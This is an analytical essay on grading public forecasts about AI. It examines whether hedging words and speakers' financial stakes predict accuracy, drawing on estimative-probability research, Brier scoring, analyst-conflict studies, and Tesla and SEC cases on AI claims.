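LEAP's specialists answer in percentages, but the people newspapers quote almost never do. None of the 38 claims in the main tally included a probability. The speakers said "will", "probably", "I think" or "could", so readers had to guess how sure they were.

If hedged wording predicts accuracy, "will" claims should come true more often than "probably" claims, and "probably" claims more often than "could" claims. If speakers hedge mainly to protect themselves, there should be no such order, and readers could ignore the hedges.

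### What "probably" means as a number

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office that issued the warning, put the chance of an attack at about 65%. A senior State Department official told Kent that he had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

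The story comes from Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which proposed a fixed scale for expressing probability in words. His first version had eleven steps, but the evidence was rarely good enough for such fine distinctions, so he cut it to five between certainty and impossibility. He gave no odds for "possible", "could", "may" and "might", because they rule out only certainty and impossibility.

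David Wark, who had consulted Kent, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to assign odds to such expressions. The table compares Kent's scale with the analysts' answers, which Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*.

| Wording | Kent's scale | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% (certainty) | 100% | 91% |
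| Almost certainly | 93%, give or take 6 | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 75% | 90% |
| We believe | Same as "probably" | 70% | 55% |
| Could | No odds | 50% | 60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20% | 85% |

Readers mostly agree on how likely "probably" means, but they disagree widely on "believe" and "could". This makes AI claims hard to interpret, because executives often say "I think", which is similar to "we believe". The policy officers who read the intelligence reports also consistently gave lower odds than the analysts who wrote them.

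Wark also asked about periods of time, and for "next few years" 34% of respondents chose two to five years, 30% two to four and 19% two to three. The claim tables count "a few years" as five, which is about as long as most readers would allow.

Later surveys found much the same. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 expressions, and on average they ranked the expressions in a consistent order. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages several older studies and puts "very likely" at 85%, "quite likely" at 72%, "somewhat likely" at 59% and "not likely" at 21%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement on most of them, but not on "possible".

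Translation adds another source of error. German accountants took the probability words in international accounting standards to mean significantly lower odds than American accountants did, according to *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022). Bill Gates's doubts about GPT-5 reached English readers through a German newspaper, so translation may have made his hedges stronger or weaker.

### Four claims scored twice

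Once each hedging word has a probability, a grader can calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome. The table scores four claims using two sets of probabilities. The first set is the analysts' most common answers. The second is the same except that it puts "could" at 20%, because Kent conceded that in everyday speech "possible" often means a low chance.

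| Claim | Came true on time? | First conversion | Score | Second conversion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd: the economy will "probably" continue as normal | Yes | 75% | 0.06 | 75% | 0.06 |
| General Motors: driverless cars "could" be for sale within a decade | No | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Zuckerberg: "probably" an AI engineer in 2025 | No | 75% | 0.56 | 75% | 0.56 |
| Schmidt: AI "will" replace most programmers in a year | No | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

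The ranking changes with the probability assigned to each word. Todd comes first under the first conversion, but General Motors beats him under the second, even though he was right and the company was wrong. If "could" means a probability *c* and "probably" means *p*, a failed "could" claim scores *c*² and a successful "probably" claim scores (1 − *p*)². The failed claim therefore gets the better score whenever *c* is below 1 − *p*, which is 25% here. Zuckerberg and Schmidt keep their places under any conversion that gives "will" a higher probability than "probably".

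### Why "could" claims can hardly be wrong

No driverless car was on sale in January 2018, but this didn't disprove General Motors' claim that one could be. Disproving it would require showing that success had been impossible in 2008, which nobody can do. If a grader treats "could" as a 50% probability, every such claim gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it comes true, so the scores can't separate accurate speakers from inaccurate ones.

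Vague forecasts likewise cannot be graded, so futurists can avoid bad scores by making few predictions that anyone can check. Luu also graded a list of well-known futurists, but could not score John Naisbitt's predictions or most of Alvin Toffler's because they were too vague. Ray Kurzweil, who makes many predictions specific enough to check, got 7% on the list Luu graded, although admirers credit him with 86%.

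"Could" claims don't belong in a Brier average, because their score depends almost entirely on the probability the grader assigns to "could". They fit better in a hit rate, which measures whether what the newspaper described actually happened. Of the 18 settled claims, only General Motors' rests on a bare "could". Two others, IBM's about its quiz match and Zuckerberg's about describing pictures to blind people, were hopes, which are even harder to refute. Dropping all three would raise the hit rate for hedged claims only from 44% to 50%.

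### The count

| Wording | On time | Late | Not yet | Overtaken | Hit rate | 95% range | Unclear (not in the hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 33% | 12% to 65% | 0 |
| Hedged | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 44% | 19% to 73% | 4 |

Flat and hedged claims did about equally well, as far as we can tell from 18 claims. There were nine of each, and the seven hits were split between them as evenly as possible.

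Among the hedged claims, weaker wording didn't go with lower accuracy either. Two of the five claims with "probably", "I think" or "I believe" came true, as did two of the four with weaker wording, such as "could", a hope or Thrun's "not confident". The hit rates were 33% for strong wording, 40% for middling and 50% for weak. This is the reverse of the order expected if hedges predicted accuracy, although one different verdict could change it.

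The clearest difference between hedged and unhedged claims is that all four claims with unclear verdicts (last column) were hedged, which would happen only about one time in ten if wording made no difference. Speakers who hedge may also be vaguer about what they are promising. Franz Och of Google said translation "should" work "reasonably well", and Altman said we "may" see the "first" agents. The hit rate for hedged claims would be 31% if all four unclear claims were counted as misses and 62% if they were counted as hits, so nobody can say which group was more accurate without settling those four.

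Comparing claims on the same subject does little to show whether hedged wording predicted accuracy. On driverless cars, three of the five flat claims and one of the two hedged ones came true. On games, speech, translation and images, neither of the two flat claims came true, but two of the three hedged ones did. None of the four claims about software and office work came true; one was flat and three were hedged.

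The flat claims about cars did well partly because they included Barra's and Waymo's claims about their own products. Without those two, only one flat claim in seven came true. People seem to speak flatly both when they have a schedule and when they are just enthusiastic, and a reader can't tell which from the word "will".

A fairer test would compare flat and hedged claims by the same person, but the tables have very few such pairs. Musk made a hedged claim about machines smarter than people and a flat one about taxis in Austin, and both missed. Zuckerberg's hedged claim about an AI engineer came true about two months late. His flat claim about code came true on time, but it is outside the main tally.

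### Confidence in larger records

A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, reports how often confident forecasts failed among the 82,361 predictions he had gathered from 284 experts. About 27% of the events they called sure things didn't happen, and about 15% of those they gave little or no chance did.

The experts' confidence was informative, since events they called sure things happened 73% of the time and events they called nearly impossible happened 15% of the time. But they were overconfident. If "sure thing" means 100%, their Brier score on the sure things was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Answering 73% would have scored 0.20.

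*Expert Political Judgment* separates calibration, which is stating odds that match how often things happen, from discrimination, which is giving higher odds to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who gives every event the same odds can be perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who says "could" about everything also has no discrimination, and is at best well calibrated.

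The study closest to newspaper claims is *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a 2011 study in which Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College graded predictions by American columnists and politicians. They sampled newspaper columns and Sunday television shows from September 2007 to December 2008, for a total of 472 predictions by 26 people, according to Hamilton College. They rated the wording of each prediction from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge.

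The tallies for the 26 people add up to 436 predictions, probably because the students left out conditional predictions whose conditions were never met. Of these 436, 229 were right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. The students sorted the people into three groups by score, counting one point for each right prediction, minus one for each wrong one and zero for each hedge.

| Group | Share of predictions hedged | Right, among the rest |
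|---|---|---|
| Nine highest scorers | 14% | 88% |
| Twelve in the middle | 22% | 63% |
| Five lowest scorers | 14% | 33% |

The best and worst groups hedged equally often. Senator Chuck Schumer and the columnist Cal Thomas both never hedged, but Schumer got 11 of 13 predictions right and Thomas got 1 of 15. The period favoured Democrats such as Schumer because they mostly predicted, correctly, that their own side would win the 2008 election.

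The students write in their paper that extreme predictions were "more likely to occur" than moderate ones. They almost certainly mean that extreme predictions were more common, not more accurate, because they go on to explain why commentators like to sound sure of themselves.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020), a larger study, may explain why hedging shows no clear pattern. It compared the explanations that the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on a public forecasting site wrote for their forecasts, and found that the accurate ones made more uncertain statements. Phrases such as "it is likely" were more common among good forecasters, and "it will be" was more common among poor ones.

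Zong and colleagues then compared the most and least accurate company earnings forecasts made by each of 19 financial analysts. The more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. They suggested that skilled people hedge more in general, but that each person is right more often when he or she feels certain.

If that is so, the two effects work against each other when a reader compares different speakers, because people who hedge may be more accurate overall but less likely to be right on the claims they hedge. The claim tables mostly have one or two claims per speaker, so they can't separate the two effects, and a near-tie between flat and hedged claims is about what one would expect. But with only 19 analysts, the evidence for the second effect is much thinner than for the first.

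### What a number adds

In 1961 the American military chiefs privately gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". He took that as good odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode and then tests whether numbers are better than words for expressing probability.

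Researchers took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on questions about world politics and rounded each one to the nearest of a few values, much as a forecaster does by using a word instead of a number. They tried two categories (like "we believe" and its opposite), three (low, moderate and high confidence) and seven (the intelligence agencies' standard list of words). Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained useful information.

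The arithmetic shows where the loss comes from. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part of the score is unavoidable, and the second comes from rounding. Moving a forecast from 1% to 7% adds 0.0036 to a score of 0.0099, or 36%. Moving one from 44% to 50% adds the same amount to a score of 0.2464, or about 1.5%. Rounding therefore worsens forecasts of rare events most in relative terms, and Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision had helped most on such forecasts.

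Many of the most important questions about AI concern events that forecasters thought improbable, but speakers have good reason to avoid numbers. Todd gave a Millennium problem a 7% chance, and the squared gap between his forecast and the outcome was 0.86. If he had written "unlikely", which Wark's analysts read as 20%, the squared gap would have been 0.64, and most readers would have forgotten the forecast.

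### Hedges that headline writers dropped

For two claims in the tables, a headline dropped the speaker's hedge. The firmer headline about GPT-5 left out Gates's admission that he could be wrong, and an April 2024 headline presented Musk's guess about machines smarter than any one person as "AI will be smarter than humans by next year".

The second change matters more to a grader because Musk's date has passed. If a guess counts as 70% confidence, as "we believe" does, his failed prediction has a squared error of 0.49. The headline's "will" counts as 100%, so its squared error is 1.00, about twice as large.

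Neither headline affects the hit rates above, because the verdict on Gates's claim is unclear and Musk's claim repeats an earlier one. Amodei's claim about code does count, and Fortune reported it without his "I think". If the table had used Fortune's wording, his claim, which was a miss, would have moved from the hedged group to the flat one. The hit rates would then have been 30% for flat claims and 50% for hedged ones, widening the gap from 11 points to 20.

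A study's results can also depend on how it counts hedged predictions. The Hamilton students reported that six of their 26 people did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse. Hamilton College's press release, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, lists nine better and two worse. The students' test counted every hedged prediction as not right. The columnist George Will, with 18 predictions right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged, was therefore rated significantly worse than a coin flip, although he was right more often than wrong.

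Repeating the test without the hedged predictions gives exactly nine better and two worse, so the press office probably got its figures this way. Both versions came from the same set of predictions and outcomes.

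## Did a stake in the claim predict accuracy?

Senator Chuck Schumer got 11 of his 13 predictions right in the Hamilton students' study, mostly by predicting that his own party would win. He was accurate even though he stood to gain if people believed him, so a stake in a claim is a reason to check it but not to assume it is false.

### Who gains from a forecast

Company leaders can gain from announcing an optimistic date. Promising driverless cars by next year can increase a carmaker's current sales, bring investors to a start-up, or raise a listed company's share price, which matters most to executives who own a lot of the shares. An optimistic date also helps with recruiting, because engineers like to work where they expect the breakthrough.

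Warnings can also serve a company's interests. When Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he was also telling employers how much his product might do for them. A warning can attract press attention or lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But it can also turn the public against the company, so it is weaker evidence of self-interest than a sales promise.

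Critics also have a stake in their claims. A writer known for a book on AI's limits loses standing if those limits disappear, and one bold prediction can make someone well known. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) gives the example of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting a war between the United States and Iran, though most of his hundreds of predictions are unresolved or wrong.

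Reporters benefit from bold dates because they make a story. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of AI coverage that found "largely positive evaluations". In 2015 AI Impacts guessed that forecasts people volunteer in public put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than survey answers do. It also guessed that forecasts from groups selected for optimism, such as people who choose to work on AI, are about two decades earlier. If so, the choice of forecasters affects the dates more than the choice of which forecasts to publish.

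### The count

Here are the 18 settled claims, sorted by the speaker's stake.

| Stake | On time | Late | Not yet | Overtaken | Hit rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 29% | 12% to 55% |
| Reputational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 9% to 91% |
| None apparent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 34% to 100% |

People with money at stake were right in four of 14 claims, and everyone else in three of four. If the seven correct claims had been distributed at random among the 18, the second group would have had three or more of them about 14% of the time.

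| Subject | Direct stake: on time / settled | No money at stake: on time / settled | Size of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 2 / 5 | 2 / 2 | Brin 3 years, General Motors at least 8.9 years; Musk's 500 taxis still missing |
| Games, speech, translation and images | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 | IBM a few weeks, Gates at least a year; Lee Sedol lost a match he expected to win easily |
| Medicine and robots | 0 / 1 | None | Hinton's longer deadline has only just arrived |
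| Software, office work and machines smarter than people | 0 / 4 | None | Zuckerberg 2 months; Schmidt, Amodei and Musk at least 6 to 16 months |
| Claims that AI would not manage something | None | 1 / 1 | No misses |

All ten misses by people with money at stake were too optimistic about AI, but all 14 of their claims were promises that AI would do something, and such a promise can miss only by being too early. The four claims by people without money at stake were all doubts about AI or forecasts that little would change. The two groups therefore differ in both stake and the direction of their claims, and the tables can't show which of the two matters for accuracy.

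A stake may mainly affect which forecasts people make. No executive in the tally predicted that his own product would fail. Bill Gates came closest by expressing doubts about GPT-5, against his financial interest, but his wider claim about a plateau held up badly.

The lead of people without money at stake will also shrink. The two claims that failed before their due dates, Brooks's about a Tesla taxi and Todd's about FrontierMath, both came from this group. Once those claims count, the group's record will fall from three correct out of four to three out of six.

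### Same knowledge, different stakes

The people who know most about a company's technology usually work for the company, so people with inside knowledge also tend to have a stake in the claims. A fairer test would compare people with similar knowledge but different stakes.

The best comparison in the tables is between two claims from January 2008. General Motors predicted driverless cars within ten years, and Sebastian Thrun, who had no cars to sell, was right to doubt it. Both knew what the cars could do, because General Motors had sponsored the team that won the Pentagon's driverless-car race two months earlier, and Thrun's team had come second.

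In the Go forecasts, by contrast, the forecaster with a stake was more accurate. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who admitted a personal stake, was right about his ten-year date, while David Levy, who also knew computer games well but had no Go program to sell, was off by 19 years.

The tables have one settled pair on each side, so they don't support either view. A third pair, from an article in which Jan Beger of the scanner maker GE HealthCare and two radiologists made different forecasts for 2035, is not yet settled. In LEAP's larger comparison, the forecasts of people in the AI industry hardly differed from those of other specialists. But few of its industry panellists work at the leading laboratories, where the stakes are highest.

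### Repeating a missed date

After missing a date by years, Musk has often not allowed more time in his next forecast, whether about self-driving or machines smarter than people. One of his driving promises ended up in court. In October 2016 he said Tesla would be able to demonstrate a fully autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York, which buyers understood to mean by the end of 2017, and he later repeated this on Twitter. *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) notes that nobody in the lawsuit disputed that Tesla still had not provided such a capability almost nine years later.

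Tesla was selling a self-driving package all that time, so money could explain why Musk kept repeating his predictions. He could also have been sincerely optimistic. Tesla told California's regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and a driving system that improves quickly at first can look nearly finished until it encounters the rare events that take longest to handle. The missed dates are consistent with both explanations.

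People with a reputation at stake can instead respond to the same pressure by changing how they judge a prediction, as Rodney Brooks did for taxis with remote helpers. Readers can see the change because his blog still shows his original predictions with his annual verdicts, whereas Musk publishes no such list.

### What finance found

The clearest evidence on conflicts of interest comes from stock-market analysts, because many of them judge the same company at the same time. When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank to run the sale. The bank's own analysts then tell investors whether to buy.

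*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations for companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by the banks that had managed the offering did worse than shares recommended by unconnected banks. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the same banks' analysts did better when they recommended other banks' clients. If anything, these analysts should have known their own banks' clients better.

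*Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that connected analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Companies report earnings within months, so an inflated earnings forecast soon embarrasses the analyst, whereas a forecast of growth over several years can't be checked until most readers have forgotten it.

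That result probably applies to AI too. Barra and Waymo made claims about their own schedules that anyone could soon check, and both were right. Claims about superintelligence or the end of programming, which are vaguer or further off, have been much less accurate.

The size of the bias in analysts' forecasts is probably different from that in AI executives' forecasts. An analyst's bank earns fees from the company, while an AI executive often owns part of it, so the executive's stake is larger. But executives, unlike analysts, can also influence whether their forecasts come true, by hiring more people or postponing other work. No one has collected forecasts of the same AI milestone, made in the same month, from dozens of people with and without a stake in the same company.

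### What being wrong costs

A stake matters less if people are penalized for mistakes, and in finance they often aren't. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed analysts' careers and found that accurate ones were more likely to move to prestigious firms. But among equally accurate analysts, the optimists did better. For analysts covering companies their own bank had taken public, optimism mattered more to their careers and accuracy less.

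Mouynes graded 135 annual outlooks from 15 institutions, including banks and the International Monetary Fund, and found a similar lack of consequences. She writes that the outlooks offer "No odds, no deadlines, no way to lose". Only 16% named the event that later moved markets. She runs an advisory firm that may compete with some of the institutions she graded, but a second researcher scored every outlook independently.

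American law gives company forecasts further protection. Congress created a "safe harbor" for them in 1995, now in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. It protects listed companies from lawsuits by investors, although not from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, and it doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under the U.S. Code, a forecast is safe if any one of these is true:

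- the company labels it as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong;
- it is too unimportant to matter to investors;
- the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Because meeting one condition is enough, most courts hold that a good warning protects even a speaker who knew the forecast was false. Critics reply that a warning can't be meaningful if the speaker is hiding what he knows.

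Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

### Tesla in court

Both protections have helped Tesla. In 2017 the company told investors it would soon make 5,000 cars a week. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, factory staff had told Musk the goal was unreasonable, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal of investors' claims in January 2021. The court held that disagreement inside a company isn't enough to prove an intent to deceive.

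Other investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge dismissed their case in September 2024, finding that most of the statements fell under the safe harbor, were too general or were not false when he made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes her order, which treated as puffery the statements that the technology would arrive "aspirationally by the end of the year" and that Tesla cars were "absurdly safe". Electrek concluded that Musk had won by persuading a judge that reasonable investors wouldn't believe him. That is fair for the puffery, but the claims over other statements failed for different reasons.

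A court and a grader can judge the same phrase very differently. A claim table would list the first of those phrases, "aspirationally by the end of the year", as a hedged claim due on 31 December and mark it "not yet". The judge considered it too vague for an investor to rely on.

The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal that December. It found that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were opinions, and that the investors hadn't shown that he didn't believe them. *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told* (Eslinger, 2025) reports the investors' argument that he needed a high Tesla share price to buy Twitter. The judges replied that he had sold his shares after the bad news came out, and that a financial motive was not enough to show an intent to deceive.

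The judges considered only whether the investors' complaint alleged enough for the case to continue, before either side could demand the other's documents, so the ruling doesn't establish that Musk believed his dates. The decision sets no precedent. The same panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

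Buyers have done little better in court so far. A Californian who paid $8,000 extra for a self-driving package sued over the cross-country promise and over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 a judge let thousands of buyers sue together over the hardware claim, which had been on Tesla's website from 2016 to 2024. She excluded the cross-country promise because probably too few buyers had seen it. Musk's 2017 tweet about it drew only about 300 reactions.

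On 16 October 2026 an appeals court also threw out the group lawsuits, because it couldn't assume that every buyer had seen the hardware claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the case continues. A group lawsuit over a forecast made to a newspaper would be even harder to bring, since few buyers could show that they had read the article.

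Thirteen days later, a court in Seoul rejected refund claims by 88 Tesla owners. According to Colliander (2026), in *Domstol*, the court ruled that the package had never promised a car that drives without human involvement.

### The SEC and false claims about the present

The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what a product already did. In the first, the SEC (2024) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they didn't. The next January, the SEC (2025) found that Presto Automation had falsely claimed its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto cooperated and paid no penalty.

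In April 2025 the SEC brought a fraud case against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) accuses him of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, while contract workers typed in many of the orders by hand. Prosecutors have also charged him, and he has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The firm advises companies on such cases and has defended Tesla and Musk.

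Two cases from 2026 come closer to forecasts. The SEC (2026) charged a Texan who had allegedly raised $12.3 million partly by promising that AI bots would trade crypto assets for investors. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a settlement over a start-up's projected revenue, its valuation and the demand it said it already had. Neither case involved a prediction of when AI would be able to do something.

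An executive who wants to impress investors is legally safer claiming that an AI capability will arrive next year than claiming that it exists now. A claim about the present is a statement of fact, which employees and documents can disprove if it is false. A wrong forecast usually brings no legal liability if it came with a warning.

The SEC could become stricter. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the agency is examining what AI companies tell investors. It also cites 2024 guidance in which SEC staff said they would look for a reasonable basis behind claims about AI's prospects. That guidance is not binding, and enforcement has fallen. The agency brought five actions against public companies in the first half of its 2026 financial year, a 16-year low, according to O'Donoghue's *SEC enforcement actions fall to 16-year low in first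 half of 2026*. Investors are suing more often. Quinn Emanuel cites the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, which counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

### The case for the insiders

Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts about language models were more accurate than those of superforecasters and the public, who had nothing to gain. Anyone who had ignored the leaders because of their stake would have been badly surprised by 2026. This is strong evidence against dismissing claims on those grounds.

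It is weaker evidence that incentives had no effect. Suppose a capability takes 12 months to arrive. An insider privately expects it in 12 months but says eight because a closer date sells better, while an outsider with nothing to gain says 30. The insider misses by four months and the outsider by 18, even though only the insider distorted the forecast. Todd also found that the leaders' remaining errors were optimistic. Both deliberate distortion and honest enthusiasm would produce this pattern.

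Comparing executives' public claims with what they say when they have nothing to sell could separate sincere optimism from deliberate exaggeration. Internal plans would be the best source for this, but companies rarely publish them. Tesla's letters to California's regulators are a partial substitute. According to the Ninth Circuit, the company was equivocal there about whether it could reach full autonomy by the end of the year, a goal that Musk was promoting to investors with some confidence. The judges did not consider this strong evidence of deceit, but a grader doesn't need to prove deceit to compare the two sets of statements date by date and measure how much more optimistic the public ones were.
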